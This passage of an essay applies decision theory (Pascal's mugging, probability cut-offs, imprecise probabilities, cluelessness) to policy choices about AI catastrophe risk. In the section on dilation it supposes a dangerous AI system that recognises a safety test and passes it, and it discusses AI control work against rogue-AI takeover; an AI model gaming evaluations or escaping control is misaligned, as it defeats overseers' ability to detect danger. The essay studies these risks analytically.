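The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky named the problem in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). A stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to kill an unimaginably large number of people if the victim refuses. The threat is almost certainly false, but the stranger can describe a vastly larger number with only a few more symbols, so the threatened harm can grow much faster than the threat loses credibility. However small a probability the victim gives the threat, the stranger can name a number large enough that paying has the higher expected value.

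*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) replaces the threat with a promise. The victim is a fictional version of Blaise Pascal, the philosopher who argued that a chance of eternal bliss justifies a religious life. The mugger offers him a large but finite reward, 1,000 quadrillion happy days, for a wallet that is worth one happy day to him. Pascal gives the promise a probability of 1 in 10 quadrillion. His expected gain is 100 days minus the one he gives up, so he hands over the wallet.

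Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* gives a version that uses existential risk. A man in a pub tells Pascal's descendant that buying him a pint will keep a brewery's vaccine laboratory open and so stop a plague that would end humanity. The descendant puts the chance of the plague at one in a billion and the chance that the rest of the story is true at one in a million, so the pint has a one in a quadrillion chance of saving humanity. If ten quadrillion people could live in the future, the pint saves ten lives in expectation. The mugger adds that every choice, even where to buy groceries, has some tiny chance of affecting human survival. The descendant hopes that these chances cancel out, but unless they are exactly equal, the small difference between them, multiplied by quadrillions of lives, determines where he should shop.

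### The charge against AI risk

Narayanan and Kapoor bring up Pascal's wager in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue that if extinction is an unfathomably large loss because it prevents every future life, avoiding it must always be everyone's top priority. Philosophy Now's *Pascals Artificial Intelligence Wager* makes this kind of argument against AI, claiming that any plausible risk of infinite losses outweighs all finite gains. But infinite losses make the options impossible to compare, because half of an infinite expected loss is still infinite. Safeguards would therefore be no better than Continue, and Halt would help only if it removed the risk completely.

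Narayanan and Kapoor also say that a 1% risk to billions of lives would imply drastic policies, such as considering a stop to AI development, and that the estimates are too weak to justify them. This objection is about the quality of the evidence and doesn't depend on the probability being tiny. A 1% risk also doesn't automatically favour a halt. In the running example, Continue is the best option at 1%, and Halt becomes the best only if the loss from a catastrophe exceeds 5,400, which is 36 times the assumed loss.

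The writer Cory Doctorow makes a different complaint in Pluralistic's *A Pascal's Wager for AI Doomers* (2026). In a public debate, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio had insisted that the possibility of dangerous superhuman AI made it irresponsible not to take precautions. Doctorow asks how anyone would know that this bet had been lost, since believers can always say that superhuman AI just needs more money and computing power. That's a fair question for anyone who treats the possibility as fixed, but someone with a credence p can answer that a long stall in progress should lower p, and that precautions stop being worthwhile once p is below the switch point for taking them.

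The most common reply is that the probabilities aren't tiny. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* describes asking people in AI safety how likely extinction was within a decade and hearing figures such as 10%, 20% and 50%, never one in a sextillion. Its own estimate, given reluctantly, is about 1%, roughly the share of Americans who are in prison or jail. People reason about chances of that size all the time.

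### The chance of making a difference

A high p(doom) doesn't fully answer the charge that acting on AI risk is giving in to a Pascal's mugging, because the probability that matters is the probability that acting makes a difference. *Is voting a Pascal's mugging?* gives an example. Suppose God will toss a coin at the end of time and send everyone either to heaven or to hell, and a stranger offers to fix the toss in exchange for your wallet. The chance of hell is 50%, but the offer is still a mugging because paying almost certainly changes nothing.

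For society as a whole, that probability can be quite high. Safeguards halves p, so even when p is 0.1% it has a 1 in 2,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. Shulman and Thornley claimed at least 1 in 1,000 for their package of measures. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) writes that if a new institute for mathematicians who want to work on AI safety could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1%, it would save over eight million lives in expectation. That figure takes 0.1% to mean a tenth of a percentage point. If the institute removed a thousandth of a 10% risk, the figure would be about 800,000. Either would be an excellent result for one institute, but the 0.1% is a supposition, not an estimate of what mathematicians can achieve.

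One person's chance is much smaller. If 10,000 people together lower the risk by one percentage point, each contributes one in a million on average. Each dollar of Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion contributes about 1 in 400 trillion, which is only two and a half times the chance that Balfour's Pascal gives the mugger's story. The dollar is still reasonable to spend if the whole package works, because the dollars' effects add up, whereas buying more pints wouldn't make the mugger's story any more likely to be true.

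A reader of the coin example objected that AI safety work may also cause a catastrophe, and that people in the field disagree about which measures do. Any estimate of the work's benefit must therefore subtract the risk it adds from the risk it removes. Suppose Safeguards has a 60% chance of halving the risk and a 40% chance of raising it by half. On average it removes only a tenth of the risk, which is too little for it to compete with Continue and Halt. For many projects, uncertainty about whether they help at all is probably a more serious problem than the size of the probability.

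### Ignoring probabilities below a cut-off

The simplest way to refuse the mugger is to treat very small probabilities as zero, as the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed in 1714, but it is hard to say where the cutoff should be. The naturalist Buffon later suggested 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy 56-year-old man would die within the day. Lewis (2023) argues in "Most* small probabilities aren't pascalian" that worries about Pascal's mugging are out of place at probabilities of 1 in a million or above, and calls 1 in 10 billion "reasonably pascalian".

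Lewis defends that line by pointing to precautions that most people consider sensible. Pilots train for engine failures, although these cause a fatal crash in fewer than one in a million flights. Astronomers look for asteroids, although the chance of a "planet killer" arriving is only about 1 in a million to 1 in 10 million per century. The flight example is weaker because the risk of a crash, unlike the asteroid risk, is low partly thanks to the precaution itself, so training may remove more risk than remains.

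Any exact cut-off also produces odd jumps. With a loss of 190 million and a cut-off at one in a million, a decision-maker whose p is just above the cut-off should give up 30 for a halt, while one whose p is just below it should give up nothing. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* looks for a principled cut-off by arguing that some probabilities are so small that they violate an implicit assumption of expected utility theory, but concedes that some arbitrariness remains. One candidate is the assumption that gains and losses average out over many similar choices. That wouldn't give a useful cut-off here, because humanity can't average out extinction even when its probability is 10%.

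A further difficulty is that people can divide one risk into many smaller ones. By Lewis's rough estimate, crossing a road once without looking carries about an 8 in a million chance of injury. A higher cut-off than his, such as Buffon's, would ignore that risk every time, but someone who crosses this way daily for 70 years has a nearly 20% chance of injury. Similarly, a 1% risk of AI catastrophe over 75 years is only about 1 in 2.7 million per day, which is below Lewis's cut-off of one in a million. He therefore suggests that a risk should count if it reaches the cut-off under at least one reasonable division. The risk of crossing the road then counts, but someone still has to judge which divisions are reasonable.

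Another option is to limit how much any loss can count. If the limit is 150, a one-in-a-million chance of disaster never adds more than 0.00015 to the expected loss, however large a loss the mugger threatens. The drawback is that all disasters beyond the limit count the same, so a person who sets it at the death of everyone now alive gives no extra weight to the loss of future generations.

Both approaches change the rule for choosing, but it may be better to examine the estimate first. *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (2026), which discusses dangers from physics, recommends bounding the probability and the impact, and searching for other hypotheses whose expected loss is as large. The mugger's story fails this test because anyone can invent a rival story that is about as plausible. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* adds the optimiser's curse, which is that the option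 that looks best is often one whose value has been overestimated. Speculative options are the most prone to this. This is a reason to shrink uncertain estimates of what a measure will achieve, though not to round them down to zero.

### The dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman reached a related problem without a mugger in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). His "dismal theorem" runs roughly as follows:

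1. Nobody knows exactly how much the climate will warm, and limited data leave even the spread of possible values uncertain.
2. Allowing for this gives the distribution a fat tail, which means that the probability of worse and worse outcomes falls only slowly.
3. On common economic assumptions, the value of an extra unit of consumption rises without limit as people's consumption approaches zero.
4. In the tail, that value rises faster than the probability falls, so its expected value is infinite.
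5. Society should therefore give up any amount of consumption today to guarantee one more unit in the future.

An expected loss can be infinite even when each possible loss is finite. Suppose a loss of 1 has a probability of 1/2, a loss of 4 has 1/4, a loss of 16 has 1/8, and so on. These contribute 0.5, 1 and 2 to the expected loss, and each further step contributes twice as much as the one before, so the total is infinite. If losses above 150 are counted as 150, the total is about 17. With a ceiling of 190 million, it is about 20,000.

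The main criticism, made by the economist William Nordhaus among others, is that the theorem depends on the assumption in step 3. People don't pay unlimited amounts to avoid small risks of death, and societies spend little on asteroids. Weitzman recognised that putting a limit on the loss makes the answer finite, but the answer can then depend heavily on that limit. The theorem doesn't apply to the running example, where the loss from a catastrophe is always 150. It matters to anyone who thinks AI's possible losses have no clear limit, because her conclusion may depend mostly on the limit she picks.

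### Big bang, low bar

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price 2023) defends the risk-management rule that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it must be before people can safely ignore it. The switch point formula implies the same, since a loss ten times larger makes the switch point ten times lower. Price was responding to a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. He argues that wrongly dismissing such a danger would be far worse than wrongly investigating it, so those who want to dismiss it should carry the burden of proof.

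His comparison is with the space shuttle *Challenger*. Engineers warned that cold weather could make the booster rockets' rubber seals fail. NASA officials challenged their advice to delay the launch, the engineers' own managers overruled them, and seven people died. NASA's management had said it aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while the physicist Richard Feynman found that its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. (Two of the shuttle's 135 flights ended with the loss of the crew, so the engineers were much closer.)

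Price accepts that the *Challenger* engineers had designed the part they were worried about, whereas AI researchers are warning about systems nobody has built yet. The example is also subject to selection bias, since people rarely remember warnings that weren't followed by a disaster. Still, the rule applies even if most warnings are wrong, as long as checking them is a small burden compared with the harm.

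Price also considers the Pascal objection that, if tiny probabilities matter, a sufficiently terrible story could justify prohibiting almost anything. He calls this reasonable and says any practical answer has to rely partly on the expertise of the people raising the concern. But he thinks the objection is irrelevant to AI, because the probabilities experts give are far from tiny. This seems right for an investigation, since an inquiry into a 1% risk has a realistic chance of finding something governments can act on. Restrictions are more burdensome, so they need a higher probability or a stronger effect, and Narayanan and Kapoor's demand for public justification has more force there. Price's rule is in this respect weaker than the precautionary principle, which can support restrictions before anyone has proved the danger.

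### Risk limits in other industries

Price offers the record of commercial aviation, about one serious accident per 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk from AI. It is unclear what would count as a flight for AI. If each year counts as one flight, the limit allows a risk of 0.00075% over 75 years. If each day counts as one, it allows 0.27% over the same period.

Regulators' limits have the same problem with units, so the table converts four US guidelines to a 75-year period, roughly from now to 2100, which many forecasts cover. The nuclear and dam figures guide regulators' decisions, but exceeding one doesn't automatically close a plant or dam.

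| Regulator and event | Guideline | Equivalent over 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission, damage to a reactor core | 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year | 0.75% |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission, large early release of radioactivity | 1 in 100,000 per reactor per year | 0.075% |
| Bureau of Reclamation, failure of a dam | 1 in 10,000 per dam per year | 0.75% |
| Federal Aviation Administration, any one type of system failure that would destroy an airliner | About 1 in a billion per flight hour | 0.07%, if one aircraft flew without a break |

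A 1% risk of AI catastrophe by 2100 would exceed all four, while a 0.1% risk would be slightly above two of them and well below the other two. By probability alone, the sceptical forecasters' estimates are not far outside what regulators accept for a single reactor or dam.

The harms are very different, though. Damage to a reactor core may kill nobody, while an AI catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity would mean more than 800 million deaths. The Bureau of Reclamation also has a guideline of 0.001 expected deaths per dam per year, so a failure that would kill 1,000 people should have a probability below one in a million per year. A 0.1% chance of 800 million deaths over 75 years is about 11,000 expected deaths per year, more than ten million times that level. Nobody wrote the guideline with human extinction in mind, and AI may bring benefits that no dam could. But an industry applying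 its usual standards would not consider a 0.1% risk of this size negligible.

### Which estimates the objection reaches

The Pascal objection does not apply to the running example's range of 0.1% to 50%, at least for decisions by governments or large companies. Even 0.1% is ten times Buffon's cut-off and a thousand times Lewis's. The objection could apply to a measure that removes only a tiny share of the risk, if the case for that measure relied on astronomical numbers of future lives and nobody had good reason to think that many such measures would together reduce the risk substantially.

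It also extends to much lower estimates of p. In Karger and colleagues' survey, asking for answers in the form "1 in X" lowered estimates so much that the same reduction would turn a 5% estimate into about 1 in 20 million. At that probability, a loss of 150 would justify almost no spending, and any case for a halt would depend on giving full weight to a remote chance of a far greater loss.

Someone who puts p at 0.1% can reject Safeguards without arguing that small probabilities of enormous losses should be ignored. At that probability, the measure costs far more than it saves, and optimal spending in Jones's model is also zero. A much cheaper programme could still be worthwhile.

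## Deciding with imprecise probabilities

A decision-maker can use expected value to choose between options only if they have a value for p, or at least know which side of each switch point p is on. Some philosophers think thin or conflicting evidence doesn't justify any single value. They would represent a careful person's belief by a set of probabilities, and they accept that the set will sometimes leave several options open.

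### Evidence that fixes no number

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, rejects this view but illustrates its appeal with an example. A stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. Nobody has statistics on such bags, and 18%, 54% and 91% all seem hard to justify as the probability that the next object will be toothpaste. By contrast, if a biased coin has landed heads in 83% of several thousand tosses, the evidence clearly supports a probability of heads close to 83%.

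Elga quotes the philosopher James Joyce, who calls imprecise credences "the proper response to unspecific evidence". Joyce's claim is about evidence, so it would hold even for someone with perfect insight into her own mind or unlimited computing power. If she saw the same three objects, she would still be wrong to settle on 54%. DiGiovanni (2026) argues similarly in *Cluelessness*, an essay on altruistic decisions, that choosing a number is arbitrary if nothing favours it over many others. On this view, the range doesn't express uncertainty about a true figure that more thought would reveal.

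There is far more evidence about AI than about the bag, but it conflicts. The sceptical and concerned forecasters of 2023 read the same background material and still disagreed about which precedents apply. It is hard to say what probability a neutral reader of that material should assign, even to the nearest ten percentage points.

Formally, the set consists of probability functions, each of which assigns an exact probability to every claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares it to a committee whose members each have precise opinions and together represent one person's belief. The lowest and highest probabilities that the members give a claim form an interval, which can leave out information in the set. For a coin of unknown bias, for example, the intervals for heads and tails both run from 0 to 1, but they don't show that each member's two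 probabilities add up to one. In the running example the interval is enough, because the losses depend only on p.

A person with a set of probabilities can be undecided between two options without finding them equally good. Someone who found Continue and Safeguards exactly equal would choose Safeguards if its cost fell from 3 to 2.9. Someone whose p ranges from 0.1% to 50% would still be undecided, because the lower cost only moves the switch point from 4% to about 3.9%, which is still within that range.

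Sets of probabilities can also represent a group without hiding its disagreements. Suppose two experts both think that two events are independent, but one gives each event a probability of 1/3 and the other gives each 2/3. Averaging makes each event 50% likely, so the chance of both would be 25% if they were independent. But the experts' probabilities that both events happen are 1/9 and 4/9, which average to 5/18, or about 28%, so averaging introduces a dependence that neither expert believes in. A set containing both experts' probabilities avoids this. Someone who averages can reply that the events are dependent given what she knows, because the first event would be evidence that the more worried expert is right.

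The encyclopedia also cites a result that is harder to answer. If people differ in both their probabilities and their values, a single compromise between them can respect every preference they share only if it adopts one person's probabilities and values. People who disagree about AI often differ on both.

### Maximality and E-admissibility

Once p is a range, each option has a range of expected losses, and the ranges can overlap. Maximality permits an option unless some other option has a higher expected value on *every* probability function in the set. Truman Bewley's model in economics, which Hill (2016) describes as the benchmark, has a similar unanimity requirement. The philosopher Isaac Levi's rule, E-admissibility, permits an option only if it is best on *at least one* function in the set.

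If p ranges from 0.1% to 50%, both rules permit all three options in the running example, because each is best somewhere in that range. The decision-maker learns only that none of the options is irrational. Seamus Bradley, whose thesis applies sets of probabilities to climate decisions, calls his conclusions largely negative and says that decisions under such severe uncertainty are inevitably difficult.

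Narrowing the range can be enough to decide between the options, even without a single probability estimate. If the decision-maker can defend a range of 5% to 30%, which lies between the switch points at 4% and 36%, both rules permit only Safeguards.

A new option can settle a choice, just as better evidence can. If p ranges from 10% to 30% and the only options are Continue and Halt, both are permissible, because they tie at 20%. Adding Safeguards settles the choice, because it beats both at every p in the range. A government that can't decide between two policies may therefore gain more by designing a third than by commissioning another forecast.

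E-admissibility and maximality can disagree when there are more than two options. Suppose instead that the safeguards added a loss of 4 and removed only a tenth of the risk, so that their expected loss was 4 + 135p. They would be better than Continue only if p were above about 27%, and better than Halt only if p were below about 19%, so they would never be the best of the three options. E-admissibility would therefore forbid them, but maximality would permit them, because neither Continue nor Halt is better than the safeguards over the whole range of p.

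Mogensen's working paper *Maximal cluelessness* (2019), which calls E-admissibility the "liberal rule", leans towards maximality. One reason is that E-admissibility can permit an option when it is compared with either of two rivals alone but forbid it when both are present, as it does with these weak safeguards. Another is that, according to Mogensen, it rules out a common form of ambiguity aversion. But E-admissibility seems to give the better answer in this case, because a lottery with a 90% chance of Continue and a 10% chance of Halt has an expected loss of 3 + 135p, lower than that of the weak safeguards at every p. Maximality would also forbid the weak safeguards if the lottery were an option.

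Under either rule, the verdict depends mostly on which probabilities the decision-maker includes in the set. If she included every published estimate, p would range from Yann LeCun's effectively zero to Roman Yampolskiy's 99%, and the set would be little help. She has to exclude some estimates as contrary to the evidence, but Mogensen concedes that there is no workable theory yet of how to do that.

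A related objection is that small changes to the set's boundaries can change the verdict. A range of 4.1% to 35% permits only Safeguards, while a range of 3.9% to 37% permits every option. It is odd to reject exact probabilities as arbitrary and then rely on exact boundaries. The encyclopedia answers that every model of belief simplifies, and that people should add complexity only as far as they need it. This is a reasonable defence of the model, but a decision-maker whose boundaries are close to a point where the verdict changes should treat the verdict as uncertain.

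### Elga's two bets

Elga argues that perfectly rational people always have precise probabilities. He imagines someone who receives two offers in quick succession, both concerning a claim H, such as that it will rain tomorrow:

- Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if it is false.
- Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false.

She knows in advance that both offers are coming, cares only about money and doesn't change her opinion about H between them. Her probability for H ranges from 10% to 80%, so the expected value of Bet A ranges from a gain of $12.50 to a loss of $5, and that of Bet B from a loss of $7.50 to a gain of $10. Refusing a bet has an expected value of zero, so maximality and E-admissibility permit her to refuse A and then B, even though accepting both would guarantee her $5. Nobody with a single probability for H would refuse both, because A is favourable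 below 60% and B is favourable above 40%.

The same pattern can occur in policy. A government might turn down a programme that is worthwhile only if AI is dangerous, and later turn down one that is worthwhile only if AI is safe, even though running both would have left the country better off either way.

Elga considers several ways to stop a person with imprecise probabilities from refusing both bets. She could act on the midpoint of her range, 45%, but then she would have to value a ticket that pays $100 if H is true at exactly $45, which is just as arbitrary as a precise probability. She could narrow her range to fit whatever she has just done, but then choosing to wear a raincoat would have to make her more confident of rain. Or she could judge the two refusals together and call the sequence irrational, even though each refusal is permissible. Elga replies that the money at stake in Bet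 B is the same whether or not Bet A came before it, so if money is all the person cares about, the earlier offer should make no difference.

Among defenders of imprecision, Levi accepted that refusing both bets can be rational, while Bradley and Steele (2014) argue in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* that Elga's assumptions about rational sequences of choices are too strong. According to the encyclopedia, if Elga's argument worked, it would also show that any two goods can be ranked, which seems too much to conclude from a pair of bets.

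Chandler's *Subjective Probabilities Need Not be Sharp* (2014) challenges the claim that no good rule for imprecise probabilities forbids refusing both bets. Under one rule that does forbid it, an agent ranks options by their lowest expected value and takes her later choices into account. If she accepts A, she will also accept B, because the two together guarantee her $5. If she refuses A, she will also refuse B, because B's lowest expected value is negative, and she will end up with nothing. She therefore accepts A. According to the encyclopedia, Elga has acknowledged this in an erratum, although the rule has drawbacks of its own.

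A simpler answer for a government that can see both programmes coming is to compare whole plans at the start. Refusing both is worse than accepting both on every probability function in the set, so maximality forbids refusing both. This works only if the government can keep to its plan, and few governments can bind their successors.

The 2026 forum post *Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, which takes its title from Elga's paper, uses his argument to dismiss the worry that deep uncertainty leaves altruists without guidance. The argument doesn't support this conclusion. Elga says that several precise probabilities may be rational on the same evidence. One person could then put p at 3% and choose Continue, while another put it at 40% and chose Halt, and neither would be mistaken. Each would know what to do, but someone who hadn't yet formed a view of p would have no reason to follow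 one over the other.

### When learning widens the range

Learning something new can widen the range of probabilities you assign to a claim, an effect known as dilation. The philosopher Roger White illustrates it with a fair coin and a claim X about which you know nothing, so your probability for X ranges from 0 to 1. He writes X on one side and its negation on the other, with the true one on the heads side, and paints over the coin so that you can't tell which side is heads. Before the toss, your probability for heads is exactly 0.5. The coin lands with X facing up, which means it landed heads if X is true and tails if X is false. Your probability for heads should therefore equal your probability for X, which ranges from 0 to 1. The same happens if the negation faces up.

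White considers this a sign that something is wrong with imprecise probabilities. If you know your probability for heads will become completely indefinite whatever you see, it seems the probability should be indefinite already.

A safety test could leave a decision-maker unsure what to do, even if she knew beforehand. Suppose she puts p at exactly 10%, so she should choose Safeguards. She can test an AI system that would cause a catastrophe if it is dangerous, and she knows that a safe system has an 80% chance of passing. A dangerous system might have only a 10% chance of passing, or it might recognise the test and have a 98% chance. After the test, p ranges from 1.4% to 12% if the system passes and from 1.1% to 33% if it fails. Either way, Continue becomes permissible alongside Safeguards.

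The usual reply is to consider each member of the set separately. Each is updated correctly, and its present probability is the average of the probabilities it could have after the test. But the members disagree about whether a pass is good news, and the range widens because this disagreement hadn't affected p before the result came in. This suggests that developers should find out how dangerous systems behave under a test before relying on its results. A decision-maker might still prefer not to see free evidence, which is odd in practice. Bradley and Steele found that maximality permits people to avoid free information in some such cases, while the rule of comparing options by their lowest expected value can require them to pay to avoid it.

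Evidence can also fail to narrow a range. If the range for p runs from 0 to 1, it will stay that wide after any evidence short of proof, because some starting probabilities are so close to 0 or 1 that the evidence barely moves them. The encyclopedia calls this belief inertia. The statistician Peter Walley accepted it as the natural result of starting from complete ignorance, and others conclude that nobody should start there.

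Evidence can shift the range in the running example, but only strong evidence would settle the choice. Suppose that, on every estimate in the set, some finding is ten times more likely if no catastrophe is coming than if one is. The range falls from 0.1%–50% to about 0.01%–9%, which rules out Halt but not the other two options. If the finding were a hundred times more likely, the upper end would fall to about 1%, and only Continue would remain.

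### When a measure might backfire

A measure meant to lower the risk may raise it instead, and the decision-maker may have no precise probability for that outcome either. For example, developers who trust a new safety test too much could become careless, and research meant to make AI systems controllable can also make them more useful and speed up their development.

Suppose Safeguards might halve the risk or raise it by a tenth. With p at exactly 10%, the expected loss from Safeguards is 3 + 7.5 = 10.5 if it works and 3 + 16.5 = 19.5 if it backfires, while the expected loss from Continue is 15. Neither option is better in both cases, so maximality permits both even if everyone agrees on p.

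The table shows which options remain permissible with and without this doubt.

| Value of p | Safeguards halves the risk | Safeguards may halve the risk or raise it by a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 10% | Safeguards | Continue or Safeguards |
| Exactly 30% | Safeguards | Safeguards or Halt |
| 5% to 30% | Safeguards | All three |
| 0.1% to 50% | All three | All three |

If p is 10%, Safeguards is worth its cost only if it removes at least a fifth of the risk. If it can only halve the risk or backfire, it removes a fifth on average when each outcome has a 50% chance. The decision-maker could therefore settle the question by showing that the measure is more likely to work than to backfire. That is often easier than estimating p, because people can test many safeguards on existing systems. However, they learn less from such tests about how companies and governments will react to a measure.

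### Cluelessness

Mogensen argues that this kind of doubt affects almost everything an altruist might do. He compares Make-A-Wish, which grants wishes to seriously ill children at an average cost of about $7,500 each, with the Against Malaria Foundation, which hands out bed nets and, by one estimate, saves a young child's life for about $4,500. The nets look far better, but studies conflict on whether saving children's lives makes the later population larger or smaller. A larger population might damage the environment or produce more inventions, and either could slightly change the chance of human extinction.

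If most of what matters lies in the distant future, these small changes outweigh the lives saved today, and nobody can say whether their overall effect is good or bad. The set should then include at least one probability function on which granting wishes does more expected good than distributing nets. Under maximality, an impartial altruist therefore has no reason to prefer either option.

Turning to causes that aim directly at the long-term future, such as spreading awareness of the dangers of AI, does not obviously help. Mogensen points out that nobody has good evidence that such efforts achieve their ultimate aims, and that their effects unfold too slowly to observe. He expects that maximality would not require people to support these efforts.

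Mogensen can't prove that a reasonable set must be this wide, and he says his argument rests largely on intuition. He is inclined to think that the usual rankings of charities are right. But he says he lacks a decision theory that takes the distant future seriously, supports those rankings and doesn't understate the uncertainty.

DiGiovanni defends a similar conclusion more firmly and applies it to AI safety work. His argument has three premises:

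1. An impartial altruist may prefer one action to another only if she has reason to think that an ideal version of herself, able to add up all the consequences, would give it the higher expected value.
2. If her grasp of the consequences is coarse enough, she has no such reason, and neither a precise estimate nor a best guess can supply one.
3. Her grasp of the consequences of any action really is that coarse, because she can describe many possible futures only vaguely and hasn't thought of others at all.

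He concludes that impartial altruism gives no reason to prefer any action to any other.

One of DiGiovanni's examples is work on AI control, meaning methods for keeping an untrustworthy AI system from doing harm. The work's overall effect is positive on some reasonable estimates and negative on others, and he thinks any way of weighing those estimates would be arbitrary. In one version, the work lowers the chance of a permanent takeover by rogue AI by two percentage points and raises the chance that benevolent humans shape the future by one point. On an arbitrary scale where the AI's future is worth 0.7, the work does good if the humans' future is worth 2 and harm if it is worth 0.2. Many people would reject the value of 0.2 outright. In another version, which is harder to dismiss, the only change is that the work raises the chance of a takeover by half a percentage point instead of lowering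 it by the same amount, which makes its overall effect negative.

DiGiovanni argues that we can't assume the unknown effects cancel out just because nobody knows which way they point, since not knowing the direction is different from knowing that the two sides are equal. For instance, discovering a new danger in a plan should change what someone expects of the dangers she hasn't yet discovered, and it would be a coincidence if the unknown effects balanced exactly both before and after the discovery.

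Another objection is that the argument proves too much, because people also have incomplete models and overlook possibilities when they choose a job or a doctor. DiGiovanni replies that people base everyday judgements on repeated experience and a fair understanding of how things work. They have neither for the distant future, and altruists have repeatedly discovered considerations that reversed their view of what helps.

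The philosophers Greaves and MacAskill disagree with DiGiovanni about how wide the set of probability functions should be. They doubt that any reasonable set contains a function on which $100 spent on AI risk saves only 0.001 lives in expectation. This is probably the most important disagreement, and neither side has data that would resolve it. Greaves and MacAskill have to be confident that the work helps more than it backfires, while DiGiovanni has to be confident that even a lifetime of study wouldn't settle whether it does.

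The argument also has less force for a decision-maker who cares mainly about people alive now. She can ignore how well AI or humans would run the universe in a million years and ask whether a measure makes a catastrophe in the coming decades less likely. That question is hard, but it has fewer possible answers, and some evidence bears on them. DiGiovanni says his conclusion covers only impartial altruism and similarly far-reaching values. Honesty and compassion, for example, can still guide people who are clueless about total consequences.

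### Guidance without unanimity

Under maximality, any one probability function in the set can prevent a measure from being obligatory. Suppose a measure's expected effect ranges across the set from an almost undetectable harm to an enormous benefit. The single function at the harmful end makes doing nothing permissible. If a trivial piece of evidence removed that slight expected harm, the measure would become obligatory, although the case for it had barely changed.

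A graded rule would avoid this jump by letting one option be better than another *to some degree*. A simple version takes the midpoint of each option's range of expected losses and divides the difference between the midpoints by half the combined width of the ranges. In the backfiring example at a p of 10%, the losses of Safeguards run from 10.5 to 19.5, with a midpoint of 15. Continue also loses 15, so this rule gives a tie as well. If the cost of Safeguards fell from 3 to 2, its midpoint would fall to 14, half the combined width would still be 4.5, and Safeguards would be better than Continue to a degree of 1 / 4.5, or 0.22. Under maximality, neither option would rank above the other at either cost.

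But the midpoint is difficult to justify. In the running example, comparing midpoints over the range from 0.1% to 50% is the same as setting p at the average of the two ends, 25.05%, so anyone who found that average arbitrary will find the midpoints arbitrary too. Elga adds in his errata, following the philosopher Sarah Moss, that someone who bets by midpoints may not behave like *any* rational person with precise probabilities. A midpoint rule can also reverse its ranking of two options when the same background consequences are added to both. Other graded rules may do better, but justifying any of them requires a reason to treat some probability functions in the set as more credible than others, and there is no such reason if the set contains only functions that the evidence can't distinguish.

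*From Cluelessness to Clarity*, a 2026 entry in a competition for responses to DiGiovanni, replaces the requirement of unanimity with a rule that favors the option with the less terrible worst case. It applies this rule to a pause in AI development. Without a pause, developers may release a misaligned system before anyone notices the problem. With a pause, reckless developers may carry on, and responsible ones may release all at once everything they have built up when the pause ends. The entry treats these worst cases as equally severe, so the new rule also gives a tie.

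The entry then suggests comparing how far further action could improve each worst case. Testing, monitoring and staged releases could reduce the danger of continuing, while agreements and better safety tools could reduce the danger of a pause. This is a useful list of things to work on, but it doesn't settle whether to continue or pause, and the entry leaves people in the industry to judge how much each measure would achieve. The method also considers only the worst cases that someone has imagined, so unforeseen consequences remain a problem.

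DiGiovanni mentions other options without endorsing them. An altruist could set aside the consequences she is clueless about and decide based on the rest, which would arguably favour causes with near-term benefits. She could also save her resources until the situation is clearer, although he questions whether anyone can justify even that without an arbitrary judgement about unforeseen effects. Waiting also has consequences in the case of AI, because other people will continue to develop it in the meantime.

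### Letting the stakes set the width

In *Confidence and decision* (2013), the decision theorist Brian Hill proposes that the width of the set of probabilities should depend on the decision. A person can be more confident in some of her beliefs than in others, and Hill suggests that the more is at stake, the more confidence she should require in a probability judgement before relying on it.

Hill gives the example of a governor who must make one decision about a factory and another about genetically modified crops. The governor's best estimate of the probability of harm is at most 1 in 100,000 in both cases. The governor relies on that estimate for the factory but not for the crops, where the harm could be much worse. Hill argues that the governor's beliefs stay the same and that the decisions differ in how much confidence they require. This is his reply to the objection that the governor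 is changing beliefs to suit the decision, which standard theory forbids.

Hill (2022) represents confidence by a series of nested sets. A small set supports many judgements but with little confidence. A larger one supports fewer, and the person is surer of them. In the running example, someone might have three:

- p is between 8% and 12%, which she believes with low confidence.
- p is between 5% and 30%, with moderate confidence.
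- p is between 0.1% and 50%, with high confidence.

Both narrower sets permit only Safeguards, while the widest permits every option, so her choice depends on how much confidence the decision requires. Hill (2019), in *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making*, defends the approach as a guide for policy under severe uncertainty. Officials often work this way, relying on a rough estimate for a pilot study but demanding much better evidence for a national programme. The approach also addresses the complaint that a single extreme estimate can block any verdict, because an estimate that appears only in the widest set does not affect minor decisions.

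Much then depends on how one measures the stakes. If the measure is the worst possible outcome, almost every decision about AI has the highest stakes, so the decision-maker must use her widest range of probabilities, which doesn't settle the choice. The stakes vary a great deal if the measure is the difference that the choice itself can make. The cheap programme, which costs 0.003 and removes 1% of the risk, can waste at most 0.003 and saves only 0.75 even at a p of 50%. Moderate confidence seems enough for stakes this low, and on the range from 5% to 30% the programme is clearly worthwhile, since it saves at least 0.075. On the widest range, the decision-maker could reject it, because it isn't worth its cost when p is below 0.2%.

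A halt is a much larger decision on either measure, because it gives up benefits worth 30 and could prevent an expected loss of 75. It would require the widest set of probability functions, on which Continue, Safeguards and Halt are all permissible. Hill's approach can therefore justify modest precautions based on moderately reliable estimates, but for the largest decisions the decision-maker needs better evidence or a rule for choosing among options when the functions in the set disagree.

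## Ambiguity aversion and planning for the worst case

When the range for p leaves Continue, Safeguards and Halt all permissible, many people would still lean towards caution, partly because a catastrophe would be terrible and partly because they dislike acting without knowing the odds. Economists call this dislike ambiguity aversion and have built decision rules on it that usually single out one option.

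### The preference behind Ellsberg's urns

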